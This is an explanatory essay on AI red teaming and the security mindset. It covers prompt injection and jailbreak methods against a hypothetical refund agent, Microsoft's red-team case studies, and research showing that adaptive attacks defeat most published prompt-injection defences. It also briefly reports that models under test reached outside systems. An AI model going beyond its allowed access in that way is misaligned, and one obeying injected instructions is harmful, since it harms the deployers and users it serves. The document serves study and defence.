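# The adversarial mindset in AI security: finding failures in deployed models by thinking like an attacker

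## What it means to think like an attacker

The adversarial mindset is the habit of asking how someone could abuse a system or make it fail, rather than how its builders mean it to work. Computer security has relied on this habit for decades, and companies that deploy artificial intelligence now apply it to large language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots, coding tools and office assistants. These systems take requests in plain language from almost anyone, and a growing number of them also send messages, run code or move money. An attacker may be able to misuse one just by giving it the right words, without breaking into anything. Companies therefore employ people to find those words, and other weaknesses, before attackers do.

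### Ants in the mail

The best-known statement of the idea is Bruce Schneier's *The Security Mindset* (2008). Schneier, who writes on cryptography and security, recalled opening a toy ant farm with a friend. Instead of ants, the box contained a card on which the buyer wrote an address so that the company could mail some. His friend was surprised that ants could be sent by post, but Schneier noticed that the company would send live ants to anyone whose address he wrote on the card. He argued that good engineering involves thinking about how to make things work, while security involves thinking about how to make them fail. He blamed neglecting the latter for weak voting machines, payment cards and medical devices.

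Ed Felten replied within a week in *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He addressed the obvious objection that a misdirected tube of ants hurts nobody. He called such a case a "harmless failure", meaning that an adversary can cause an odd outcome but not a directly damaging one. He wanted designers to remove these oddities anyway, because a clever adversary can combine several into something dangerous.

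Felten gave the example of companies that wanted no replies to their automated messages and often sent them from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not control. Someone registered the domain and began receiving the stray mail, including bounced messages that contained bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. The companies could have avoided this by working out in advance what mail might end up there, or by assuming, without working out how, that using the domain would cause trouble. Felten preferred the second approach because it does not depend on the designer being clever.

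Readers of both pieces objected that good engineers think about failure all the time; one pointed out that an engineer may choose a bolt that snaps before an expensive casting does. Pat Cahalan, commenting under Schneier's essay, gave what seems the best answer. Engineers mostly study failures that nobody intends, such as a flood or a lightning strike, while security analysts study failures that an intelligent opponent arranges. Such an opponent can make an unlikely failure much more likely. A commenter on Felten's reply imagined a program that marks the start and end of an attachment with 32 random bytes. The chance that the attachment contains the same bytes by accident is almost zero. But if the program derives them from the clock and a counter, an attacker who can guess both may write a file that contains them, and the chance might rise to one in a hundred.

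### Whether people can learn it

Schneier suspected that the mindset is far harder to teach than cryptography or safecracking, so he was interested in a University of Washington course in which Tadayoshi Kohno's students posted security reviews of everyday things. One student had collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name, and in her post she considered how a thief could do the same.

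That is an anecdote. In *Teaching the Security Mindset* (2012), a discussion on Schneier's blog, a computer science professor objected that a paper about a classroom cheating exercise had no data behind its claims. The professor suggested taking 20 students who did the exercise and 20 who did not, having all of them build a secure system a year later, and comparing how secure the systems are.

Two teams have measured something easier, how students do on test questions. Young and Krishnamurthi (2021), in *Early Post-Secondary Student Performance of Adversarial Thinking*, set written questions in an introductory computing course at Brown University that began with 122 students. The tasks included altering a passage to trick a plagiarism detector and finding ways to abuse a feature of the class discussion forum. The students did fairly well long before they had a good understanding of the technology,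 though in several cases they explored less than they could have. Hamman, Hopkinson and colleagues, in *Teaching Game Theory to Improve Adversarial Thinking*, gave students two hours on basic game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. The students' ability to anticipate other people's strategic moves improved by a statistically significant amount between a test before the lesson and one after it.

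Both results suggest that the ability to reason this way isn't limited to a gifted few. But neither shows that the students would do it unprompted, whereas Schneier describes security professionals as people who "just can't help it".

There is less evidence that the mindset is distinct. In *The security mindset*, Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 cybersecurity professionals who strongly identified as having it. They identified three connected activities: monitoring for anomalies, investigating whether an anomaly hides a flaw, and evaluating how much the flaw matters in its wider setting. These activities fit Felten's harmless failures well, since those are anomalies that most people notice but don't pursue. The interviewees also described downsides, including pressure on their mental health, tension at work and harm to personal relationships. But because the study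 recruited people who already claimed the mindset, its results describe how they understand their own thinking. Its results can't show whether other careful people think differently or whether the habit makes anyone better at the job.

Thinking like an attacker does not seem to be limited to specialists. Tahaei, Jenkins and colleagues (2021), in *I Don't Know Too Much About It*, found a range of attack mindsets among the computer science students they interviewed, along with a tendency to trust other people's code. *Understanding phishing discussions on stack overflow and information security stack exchange* reports similar questioning of assumptions among developers on two web forums, though people who post about phishing are not a random sample. Some security educators doubt that there is a single mindset and would rather teach several attitudes suited to different jobs. Young and Krishnamurthi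 also worry that the phrase "thinking like a hacker" is circular if a hacker is anyone who thinks that way. They prefer a definition under which anyone can think adversarially at one moment and not at another. Under that definition, an organisation can ask people to think adversarially as a task.

### From war games to red teams

A red team is a group assigned to attack a system, with permission, to find its failures. *Red Teaming is a Critical Thinking Exercise* (Pendleton, Gupta and Majumdar) traces the practice to the Prussian army of the early nineteenth century, which adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that ran military simulations for the US government, used red for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency applied the idea to computers in the 1980s, with independent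 evaluators who played the attacker against classified systems, and the Department of Defense set up formal red teams after the attacks of September 2001. AI companies have since adopted the name. This history relies on popular accounts, so the dates are approximate.

Permission matters because attackers and defenders think the same way. When a reader asked Schneier about the resemblance between the security mindset and the criminal one, he answered that the two are deeply similar and that the difference is in how a person acts on them. Red teams therefore work under written rules. *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) describes the rules for Google's AI Red Team. Its members may attack only systems that Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns and manages. They may not bribe or threaten anyone or touch real customer data, and they must log everything they do. Outside researchers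 often follow coordinated disclosure, the custom of reporting a flaw privately, allowing time for a fix, and then publishing.

### A shop's refund agent

Suppose a shop connects a language model to its support mailbox, order records and payment system. The model reads each email, looks up the order, and can refund up to £100 without staff approval. This makes it an agent, a model that acts through tools such as email, a browser or a code repository.

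Before attacking a deployed model, a red team would write a threat model, a description of who might attack, what they want, what they can reach and what harm would follow. The team can also ask which assumption the attack breaks, making five questions in all.

1. Who is the attacker? Anyone with an email address. Most will be customers who fancy free goods, but a professional fraudster might run fifty accounts.
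2. What do they want? Refunds on things they intend to keep, or other customers' names and addresses.
3. What can they reach? They can send emails and attachments, type into the notes field at checkout, and read the agent's replies. These points make up the attack surface, which is every point at which an attacker can put something into a system or get something out. They cannot log in to the payment system.
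4. Which assumption do they break? The shop assumed that an email would describe a problem. This one contains orders for the agent.
5. What harm follows? Up to £100 a time until somebody notices, and possibly a leak of personal data.

Fabian and Rosenblatt say an exercise at Google starts in much the same way, with the team defining the attacker and the attacker's capabilities and goals. Microsoft's red team has its own scheme for describing attacks. Fabian and Rosenblatt add that the vast majority of AI security problems appear only once a company has built a model into a product and let it act. The shop's model, for example, could only promise a refund if it had no tools to pay one.

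A functional tester and an attacker would look at the same parts of this agent and try different things.

| Part of the agent | What a functional tester checks | What an attacker tries |
|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | The agent finds an order from a name and number | Giving a stranger's name and order number |
| Refund limit | A £150 claim goes to a member of staff | Splitting it into two claims of £75 |
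| Reading email | The agent understands a long, badly spelt complaint | Placing text meant for the agent in an attachment |
| Refusing claims | The agent declines a claim that comes too late | Posing as a manager, or inventing an emergency |

The agent could pass every check in the middle column and still lose money to every attack in the right-hand column. The first two attacks are old-fashioned fraud that would also work on a careless clerk, but they belong in the exercise because a thief has no reason to prefer an attack that involves AI.

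The text in the attachment is a prompt injection, which is a set of instructions placed in material that a model reads and follows as if its user had given them. The false manager is attempting a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. The two can be hard to tell apart with this agent, because a customer's email is both a conversation and a document. The difference is clearer if the agent opens a parcel-tracking page for an honest customer and a third party has planted instructions on the page. The injection can then work even though nobody in the conversation is attacking anything.

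A safeguard is any measure that aims to stop misuse, such as the £100 limit or the training that leads the model to refuse certain requests. The shop might also add a safety classifier, a separate model that checks requests or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that gets past the safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. How much any jailbreak matters depends partly on its capability gain, meaning what it lets an attacker do that other available tools don't. Getting the shop's agent to write an essay on picking locks gains an attacker almost nothing, because the same information is available in a library.

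A trust boundary is a point where data from a less trusted source enters a more trusted part of the system. One lies between the mailbox and the model, and another between the model and the payment system. The shop would benefit from a check at the second boundary, where ordinary software, rather than the model, can confirm that the order exists, that the goods have come back and that nobody has already received the money.

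Felten's advice applies here too. Suppose a customer's email signature contains a joke instruction, and the agent follows it by signing its reply with a pirate's name. The reply is evidence that a stranger's text can steer an agent with access to the order records and the payment system. A busy team might still laugh and close the ticket because no money has moved.

### How this differs from ordinary software

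Programmers can usually keep commands and data apart. A shop's website sends its database a command with a placeholder for the customer's name and supplies the name separately, so the database treats it as a name even if the customer has typed a command. A language model receives the shop's instructions, the customer's email and the order record as one run of text, and its output depends on all of it. Developers can label the parts and train the model to give the shop's instructions more weight, but this only makes the model more likely to follow them, whereas the database's separation is close to guaranteed.

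A model's behaviour also varies between runs, so the same email may fail nine times and work on the tenth. Fabian and Rosenblatt compare attacks on AI to social engineering, the practice of manipulating people into giving access or information, rather than to the repeatable exploits of traditional hacking. Suppose a fraudulent email wins a refund on 1% of attempts and each attempt is independent. A tester who sends it 20 times has an 82% chance of never seeing it work (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). A fraudster who sends it 200 times has an 87% chance of getting at least one refund (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87). Both 1% and 87% are legitimate attack success rates, because the term covers both the share of attempts that work and the share of tasks in which an attack works within a set number of attempts. An attack success rate therefore means little unless the number of attempts is reported with it.

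Repairs are also less certain. A programmer who corrects a faulty comparison in the refund limit fixes the bug for every amount, but training the agent to resist one wording of a fraudulent claim may leave it vulnerable to a paraphrase, a translation, or the same claim spread over three emails. The shop cannot easily tell which other versions the agent will now resist, so replaying the old email is a poor test of the fix.

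### What a failed attack proves

A single successful attack proves that the agent can be made to pay out, while a failed attack shows only that this attack failed. If the same email fails 300 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level, and those failures can't be used to estimate the success rate of an email that nobody has written yet.

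The gap is widest when the attacker can learn. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or adjusts the attack using knowledge of the defence. The shop's new filter for suspicious phrases may catch every one of last year's fraudulent emails in testing, but a fraudster who notices which emails get through will change the wording until the filter passes it. Published defences for AI models have a history of failing this way. Pendleton and colleagues repeat OpenAI's warning, from an account of its own practice, that red teaming alone is "not a panacea" for assessing risk.

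Finding more attacks narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* calls imagining attacks and parrying each one "ordinary paranoia", and argues that the other half of security is defending against mistakes in one's own assumptions. In its example, the ordinary paranoid protects a file of passwords by moving it somewhere harder to read, which helps only if the new place really is harder to read. The standard remedy avoids relying on that assumption by storing the passwords in a scrambled form that is of little use to a thief who reads the file.

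For the refund agent, the equivalent is to suppose that an attacker already controls everything the model does, and to ask what the payment system would still block. If that system limits payments on the agent's instructions to £500 a day, the attacker can't take more than that, whatever they write. The limit works only if the payment software adds up correctly, but programmers can check a running total far more thoroughly than they can check every email a stranger might send.

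## How company red teams work: Microsoft and two interview studies

Microsoft set up a team to attack its own AI in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what the team learned from more than 80 operations, covering more than 100 products, between 2021 and October 2024. The team first looked for ordinary security holes and ways to fool older kinds of machine learning. Its work grew after ChatGPT's release in 2022, when Microsoft began connecting language models to tools, databases and outside sources of information, and letting some of them act on a user's behalf.

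Apps and features made up 45% of the products, models 24%, plugins 16% and copilots (Microsoft's name for assistants that work inside other software) 15%, according to SC Media's trade-press article *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*. So about three-quarters of the products had other software around the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't say how many flaws the team found, how serious they were or how many Microsoft fixed, so these figures measure the team's effort rather than its results.

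### Describing an attack

The team's scheme for describing an attack has five parts.

1. System: the model or application under test.
2. Actor: the person whom the testers imitate.
3. Tactics, techniques and procedures: a tactic is a stage of the attack, such as reconnaissance; a technique is a method, such as a jailbreak; a procedure is the set of steps that reproduces the attack.
4. Weakness: the flaw that lets the attack work.
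5. Impact: the harm that follows, such as leaked data or hateful content.

Where possible, the testers match tactics and techniques to two public catalogues from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. ATT&CK covers attacks on computer systems in general, and ATLAS covers attacks on AI.

For the shop's refund agent, this scheme would produce much the same entries as the five questions, except that the actor in Microsoft's scheme may mean no harm. A customer who writes to the shop in distress and gets a cruel reply has exposed a failure without trying to. Microsoft's testers imitate such users too, and in one case study they examined how chatbots respond to people in distress.

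The scheme also reflects a division of labour. The red team only identifies risks, while the product teams have the resources to fix them. A written procedure is useful because it lets the product teams reproduce the flaws they must fix.

### What the eight lessons change

Three of the paper's eight lessons affect what a tester chooses to attack. One is to understand what a system can do and where people will use it, by starting from a possible harm and working back to ways of causing it. A model that summarises patient records deserves more attention than the same model in a creative-writing tool. Larger models can often read Base64, an encoding that rewrites data as letters, digits and a few symbols, so an attacker might hide a harmful request in it. Trying this on a small model that can't read Base64 would probably waste the tester's time. Among Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the larger ones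 were generally better at following instructions, which may also have made them easier to jailbreak.

Another lesson is that language models amplify existing security risks as well as adding new ones, so testers should still look for old faults such as passwords in source code and out-of-date components. A further lesson is that red teaming differs from safety benchmarking because it involves looking for harms that nobody has listed yet.

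Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend trying simple attacks first. Many academic researchers have worked on gradient-based attacks, which use a model's internal numbers to calculate how to change the input so that the output moves towards what the attacker wants. These take a lot of computing power and typically require full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't provide. Handwritten prompts often work just as well, and sometimes better. The paper cites a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of web pages that had got past a phishing detector. In 100 likely examples, the attackers had used tricks such as cropping, masking or stretching a company's logo.

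A simple attack can still have several steps. In one operation, the testers wrote their prompts by hand. They used prompts in a language rare in training data to find an application's internal functions, then planted instructions that led the model to write a script calling those functions. They ran the script to extract private user data.

Two more lessons cover what to automate and what to leave to people. Microsoft has too many AI products for its team to test them all by hand, so the team built PyRIT, an open-source toolkit that helps testers write prompts, run attacks and score replies. But in a summary of the paper for business leaders, Microsoft warns that language models judge answers about medicine, cybersecurity or weapons less reliably than they recognise hate speech. It adds that most safety evaluations are in English. Testers therefore need to know when to bring in a doctor,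 a chemist or someone from another culture.

The remaining lessons are that harmful content is pervasive but hard to measure, and that securing a system is never finished. Measurement is hard because people disagree about what counts as harmful, and nobody fully understands why a model responds badly to one prompt and not another. To keep improving security, the paper recommends "break-fix cycles", in which testers attack, developers repair, and the testers attack again. The aim is to make an attack cost more than it gains. For the refund agent, this might mean that a fraudster has to spend more than £100 worth of effort to win a £100 refund, though that is less reassuring when the attacker isn't after money.

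### A picture and a video file

In one of the paper's five case studies, the testers attacked a vision-language model, which takes a picture and a written request and replies in text. The model usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but often complied when the testers put the instructions in the picture instead. In the example SC Media describes, it gave advice on identity theft.

Another case study is about an application that uses AI to process video. It contained an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common open-source program for handling video files, with a well-known server-side request forgery flaw. This kind of flaw lets an outsider make a company's server send requests on their behalf, including to internal addresses they can't reach directly. An attacker could have uploaded a malicious video file to reach internal resources and gain greater privileges on the system.

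| Question | Instructions in a picture | Malicious video file |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the attacker? | A user of the model | Anyone who can upload a video |
| What do they want? | Help with something illegal | Access to internal systems |
| What can they reach? | The model's picture and text inputs | The application's upload feature |
| Which assumption do they break? | A model that refuses typed words will refuse the same words in a picture | Software that plays videos correctly is safe to use on a stranger's file |
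| What harm follows? | The model gives criminal advice | The attacker reaches private resources and gains privileges |

The flaw in the video application seems more serious than the picture attack. Advice on identity theft isn't hard to find, so the picture attack probably adds little to what an attacker can do, whereas a route into a company's internal systems is very useful. Updating FFmpeg could have stopped the video attack, but refusal training couldn't, because the flaw didn't depend on what the model would say. A tester who only chatted with the application would have missed it.

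The picture attack is harder to fix. Microsoft's testers blamed insufficient safety training, but more training is not guaranteed to stop the attack. The paper also describes the attack's success rate only as "usually" and "often", so it would be difficult to tell how much a fix had helped.

### Why red teaming is not benchmarking

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a method for scoring the answers, so it is easy to repeat and useful for comparing models. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that it can't replace a red team because it measures harms that somebody has already defined, and a new capability may bring new kinds of harm. A benchmark score also doesn't reflect how a model is used. The patient-records tool and the creative-writing tool could run the same model and get the same score, even though a mistake is more serious in the patient-records tool, where it could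 hurt a patient.

The paper's example of a new harm is an automated scam. The testers jailbroke a state-of-the-art model to accept the goal of defrauding someone and gave it information about persuasion techniques. They then connected it to a speech-to-text program and a natural-sounding text-to-speech program so that it could talk with a victim. A list of dangerous questions would probably not reveal this risk, since much of the danger came from connecting the model to two ordinary tools. The testers showed that the parts could work together, but not how many people the system would deceive.

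Red teaming and benchmarking can still be used in sequence. Microsoft calls red teaming the first step in identifying harms, followed by measuring and managing them. Testers who find an unfamiliar failure can help define it and build probes for others to run repeatedly. A benchmark may then be the better way to check whether a later version of the model has become worse.

### How Google divides the work

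Microsoft's red team handles both security holes and harmful content, while Google divides this work among several teams. Fabian and Rosenblatt describe an AI Red Team that works alongside Google's traditional red team, while the company's Trust and Safety staff test for content abuse. The AI Red Team imitates attackers including governments, criminals and malicious employees.

Real attackers don't care which department owns a weakness, so Google's traditional and AI red teams sometimes carry out an attack together. The traditional team might compromise an internal system and move through the network until the AI specialists can reach their targets. Microsoft also combines conventional security skills with knowledge of AI, but does so within one team.

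Google's testers also decide what is realistic by consulting recent research and the company's threat-intelligence staff, who track attackers' activity. They have fewer past attacks to draw on than a traditional red team because, as Fabian and Rosenblatt wrote in March 2026, real attacks on AI had so far been rare. After an exercise, the testers compare their activity log with what the defenders (the blue team) detected and missed, since the finding depends on whether and how quickly an attack was noticed.

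These are the companies' own accounts of their work, and neither describes a serious flaw that the red team missed. People who aren't speaking for their employers describe a less orderly process.

### What gets in the way

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. The group included company testers, contractors, engineers who tested alongside their main job, university researchers, a product manager and an expert on crisis management. More than half had under a year's experience. The researchers recruited people through professional and social networks, then asked them to suggest others. They used the first two interviews to refine their questions, and the other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average.

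Testing often started late in development. Eleven interviewees described testing that began after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. At that stage a serious finding means expensive rework and a delayed launch, so managers have a reason to hope that testers find nothing serious. One contractor said that on the fifth day of a test his boss hinted that they should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later.

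Another contractor described a test of weather-prediction software. His team produced fake reports of weather disasters, and managers at first thought the reports might make good publicity on social media. The testers also got into the system behind the software and paused its sensors. The flaw was in the system's basic design, and the defenders couldn't repair it. The managers became furious and ordered the team to stop the attacks. Ren and colleagues don't report whether anyone fixed the flaw.

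Some organisations narrowed the test before it started. The crisis-management expert, who tested a government chatbot, received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any. At a social media company, four people divided up a list of keywords and discussed only those words. Testers who work through lists like these are running a benchmark, even if their employers call it red teaming. An engineer at an online retailer said her company did only the minimum. It didn't want to be the least compliant company in its industry, but it was content to be the second least, because regulators were unlikely to single it out.

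One interviewee said that testers who knew how the developers had trained a model looked for faults along the same lines and became less creative. The crisis-management expert recalled a manager who told testers to skip any technique already published online, assuming the engineers had fixed it. A red team ought to test that assumption, especially since Microsoft's testers found that simple, well-known attacks often work.

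Testers also tended to have less standing than the people whose work they attacked. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. On another project, the entire red team was four part-time interns. Several interviewees both looked for flaws and proposed repairs, two jobs that Microsoft keeps separate. Combining them may speed up repairs, but it also gives testers who expect to fix the flaws a reason to find fewer of them.

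Ren and colleagues found fewer things that helped. One interviewee described a small team that used ChatGPT to turn a single piece of misinformation into many versions for testing, and then began to lead exercises that the blue team had led. That interviewee's company also recruited particularly disruptive users to work beside its professional testers. Of the 15 interviewees, 11 had high hopes for automated red-teaming tools but didn't rely on the ones available.

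The researchers recommend involving testers throughout development and doing more research with users, including malicious ones. Both ideas seem sensible, and testing early would at least make a design flaw easier to fix. But the study didn't compare early and late testing. Its sample of 17 people, some of whom recommended each other, also can't show how common these problems are in China or anywhere else. The study doesn't include the views of the managers who wanted the blue team to win.

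### People who attack models for fun

Attackers outside a company have no manager to tell them which techniques to skip. *Summon a demon and bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2025) reports interviews with 28 people who attacked language models, mostly in their own time. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, shortly after ChatGPT appeared. The researchers approached the people most active in online discussions, asked them for further names, and invited interviewees to share their screens while attacking a model. The group included scientists, an artist, a penetration tester (someone who breaks into computer systems with permission), and a person who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Some worked on professional red teams.

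Most of the interviewees attacked models for fun. One asked, "Does it need a purpose?" Many were also curious about the models, or worried about what might happen if nobody tested them openly. Others hoped to get a job or an audience. None said they wanted to do harm, but the researchers had recruited people who shared their attacks in public, so thieves and spies were unlikely to be in the sample.

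Inie and colleagues sorted 35 techniques into 12 strategies and five broad categories. The techniques in each category can break a different assumption about how a model's safeguards work.

| Category | What the attacker does | An assumption it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Changes the form of a request, for example with code or an encoding, or imitates the developer's instructions | The model will recognise a harmful request in any form and know who wrote it |
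| Rhetoric | Uses distraction or persuasion, or asks for slightly more each time | A series of small, acceptable steps will end somewhere acceptable |
| Possible worlds | Describes an imaginary place or computer with different rules | The model will apply its usual rules in an imaginary setting |
| Fictionalising | Asks for a poem, a game or a story, or gives the model a character to play | A change of genre won't affect what the model refuses |
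| Stratagems | Generates another answer to the same prompt, or asks the model to suggest an attack | A model that has refused once will keep refusing |

Many of the techniques no longer work on popular models, partly because developers could read about them online. The strategies tend to last longer, since a model that learns to refuse prompts using one well-known character may still comply with prompts using another.

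The interviewees relied more on intuition and experience than on formal knowledge. They usually improvised, changing an attack in response to each of the model's answers, and most spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on a single attempt. They also borrowed freely from each other. Members of one professional red team began with an academic framework, then started over and copied what people on Twitter were doing. Fabian and Rosenblatt likewise say that many attacks on AI don't require a doctorate in computer science or mathematics, and that an attacker's mindset is more important.

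Interviewees were weakest at keeping records. Most had no organised way of storing their prompts or the model's answers, and many thought they should have one. This matters more to a company than to a hobbyist, because the company's developers will struggle to fix a failure that the tester can't reproduce. One interviewee described a more systematic method of listing different approaches along one side of a spreadsheet and sensitive characteristics, such as race or age, along the other, then looking at each combination. The table shows which combinations the tester hasn't tried as well as where the model has failed.

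Inie and colleagues wanted to map the activity of attacking models, and deliberately included unusual cases. They did not try to measure how often attacks succeeded or how common each motive was. When an interviewer asked whether people could provoke any model into misbehaving, one participant said yes and couldn't remember his team ever failing. That is one person's recollection about the models of early 2023, so it is weak evidence of how long such an attack would take now.

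### Whether red teams look too narrowly at models

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that red teaming at AI companies has lost much of its purpose. In their view, current teams look mainly for flaws in models and neglect the software, people and institutions around them. They also object that companies test systems they have already built, when red teams should question a project's assumptions from the start.

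They propose red teaming at seven stages of a system's life: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI. At the data stage, it would look for ways to corrupt the training material, and at retirement it would ask what happens to stored data and to anyone who still depends on the system. For the shop, the team might ask at inception whether a refund form would work instead of a language model with access to the payment system.

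Microsoft's record is evidence that the claim about models doesn't apply to its own team. Only 24% of the products were models alone, and the team found the FFmpeg flaw by examining the software around a model. Majumdar and colleagues cite Bullwinkel and colleagues to support their criticism. The citation is partly fair, because Microsoft's testers also warn against attacking the model and ignoring the rest of the system. But the warning is about a habit in the field, and doesn't show that Microsoft's team shares it.

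The product shares don't show how much time the testers spent on each part of a system, and the paper doesn't give that breakdown. A team can test a whole application and spend most of its time on the model inside. Three of Microsoft's five case studies are about what a model will say: the instructions in a picture, the automated scam and the replies to users in distress.

The criticism about timing is better supported. In the picture, scam and video cases, the testers attacked a model or application that already existed. The paper has no example of a red team persuading colleagues to abandon an idea before they built it. Eleven of Ren's interviewees described the same late start. Break-fix cycles make testing less of a one-off event, but they can't begin until a model or application has been built.

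If red teaming covers law, data storage and plans for retiring a system, as in the seven-stage proposal, it becomes hard to distinguish from general risk management. Someone who is good at tricking a chatbot may have little to contribute on data-retention law. Majumdar and colleagues would bring in policy experts, ethicists and specialists in the relevant field, but they acknowledge that coordinating everyone would be a serious challenge. A company could adopt the early questions without giving all of this work to its red team.

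Their advice on follow-up is easier to apply. An organisation should track the problems that testers find, rank them by risk, fix the important ones, and check that the fixes haven't caused new problems. It may reasonably leave some flaws alone, but Majumdar and colleagues consider red teaming without this process merely "performative". They also want companies to share standard ways for outsiders to report flaws. Microsoft recommends repeated rounds of attack and repair, and Google's testers send written accounts of their attacks to the relevant staff. Neither company's account includes the share of findings that led to a repair, which would be a better sign of a working red team than the number of products it has tested.

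### Keeping the testing safe

A red team can cause the damage it is trying to prevent. The weather-software testers paused sensors, and if those sensors were feeding a live service, the test could have given someone a bad forecast. A written scope reduces this risk by specifying which systems the testers may attack and when they must stop. Google's testers may not touch real customer data, so they create synthetic accounts to attack. They also keep a log of their activity, which lets the blue team tell an exercise from a real attack and protects the testers if anyone later questions what they did.

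A model with tools can send requests wherever its connections allow, so the test environment needs technical barriers as well as written rules for people. It needs barriers such as invented data, accounts with few privileges, and no route to systems outside the exercise. In 2026 several laboratories disclosed that models under test had reached outside systems.

The testers also need protection, because some spend their days reading or watching violent, sexual or hateful material to judge whether a model should have produced it. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend giving them ways to step back from the work when necessary and support for their mental health. Most of the companies that Ren and colleagues heard about offered no formal psychological support. One tester said his company gave some guidance in meetings but left employees responsible for their own mental health.

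Companies sometimes protected one group of workers by exposing another to disturbing material. At the online retailer, men complained that looking at AI-generated pornography was affecting their lives, and managers gradually gave the work to women, whom they considered more stable and less likely to resign. Automated labelling could spare people some of this material, but another interviewee pointed out that someone must first label the disturbing examples used to train the tool.

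## Twelve published defences retested by determined attackers

A company's red team attacks products that other people built, but researchers who invent a defence usually test it themselves. They tend to overrate it, though not necessarily through dishonesty. In a typical test, they run a public collection of attacks with and without the defence and count how many still work. Other people wrote those attacks before the defence existed, so none of them is an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with this defence in mind.

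### The same mistake with images

Researchers made this mistake with image classifiers before they made it with chatbots. A small change to a picture, often too small for a person to notice, can make a classifier mistake one object for another. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Attackers usually make one with a gradient-based attack, changing the pixels slightly and recalculating the gradient after each change.

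Some defences disrupted this calculation without making the classifier any more reliable. Attacks that relied on the gradient failed, so the defences looked strong. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found this effect in seven of nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference that year. All nine had been presented as able to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, though none had a mathematical proof. The researchers developed ways around each form of the problem. When one layer of a defence blocked the calculation, for example, they could calculate the gradient using a similar layer that didn't.

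Defence researchers responded by testing their work with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost none did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. The team then chose thirteen recent defences and got past every one. Many of the inventors had tested their defence with an attack that beat an earlier one, without adapting the attack to their own.

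The successful attacks were simpler than the ones the inventors had tried, and they needed no new techniques. For each defence, the team read the paper and the code, guessed why it might fail, built an attack on that guess, and revised the attack when it didn't work. Some complicated defences depended on one or two parts, so the team attacked only those parts. One group of inventors didn't reply, and the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own attack.

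### Twelve defences for language models

Carlini and Tramèr also helped repeat the exercise on language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argued that testing of language-model defences had become worse than testing of image-model defences was a decade earlier. Developers were reusing fixed lists of prompts or running a general-purpose attack without adapting it to the defence. The team, which included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve defences of four types.

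| Type | How it works | What it assumes | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds text that marks trusted material, repeats the user's request or discourages harmful answers | A clear reminder will outweigh the attacker's words | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, over 95%; RPO, 98% |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Resistance to known attacks will carry over to new ones | Circuit Breakers and StruQ, 100%; MetaSecAlign, 96% |
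| Filtering | Uses a separate model to flag suspicious text | An attack looks different from honest text | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, 90% or more; PIGuard, 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden test that an attack should disturb | The attacker can't pass a test they don't know about | MELON, 95%; Data Sentinel, bypassed in every case |

Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. For MetaSecAlign, the reported rate was 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates a workplace where an agent handles messages, calendars and travel and encounters planted text meant to divert it. Nasr and colleagues used 80 AgentDojo scenarios for most of the prompt-injection defences and other benchmarks for the rest, following the original papers. Because the benchmarks differed, the percentages can't be used to rank the twelve defences.

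The fixed attack that comes with AgentDojo never worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence in place, so anyone who used it to test a useless defence on that model could have reported a perfect result. The team's automated search for better attacks succeeded in 75% of the same scenarios.

Some defences helped GPT-5 Mini. The search succeeded in 47% of scenarios with Spotlighting, which marks the trusted text, and in 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues say that prompting defences add no robustness, which seems too harsh for this model, although they also report that results vary a lot between runs of the search. Spotlighting made almost no difference for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the search succeeded in 99% of scenarios with it and 100% without it.

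Many successful injections read like ordinary office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block legitimate messages. The agent already completed fewer of its normal tasks with some filters. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of these tasks with no filter, but only 39% with either Protect AI's detector or PIGuard.

### Propose, score, select, update

In all of Nasr and colleagues' attacks, the attacker proposes text, scores how well it works, selects the most promising attempts, and updates the method for the next round. The team carried out this loop in four ways.

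| Method | Propose | Score | Select | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Calculate which pieces of text to replace | Measure how likely the model is to give the wanted output | Keep the best replacements | Put them into the text and calculate again |
| Reinforcement learning | An attacking model writes an attempt | Apply a scoring rule written for that defence | Favour the high-scoring attempts | Adjust the attacking model's internal numbers |
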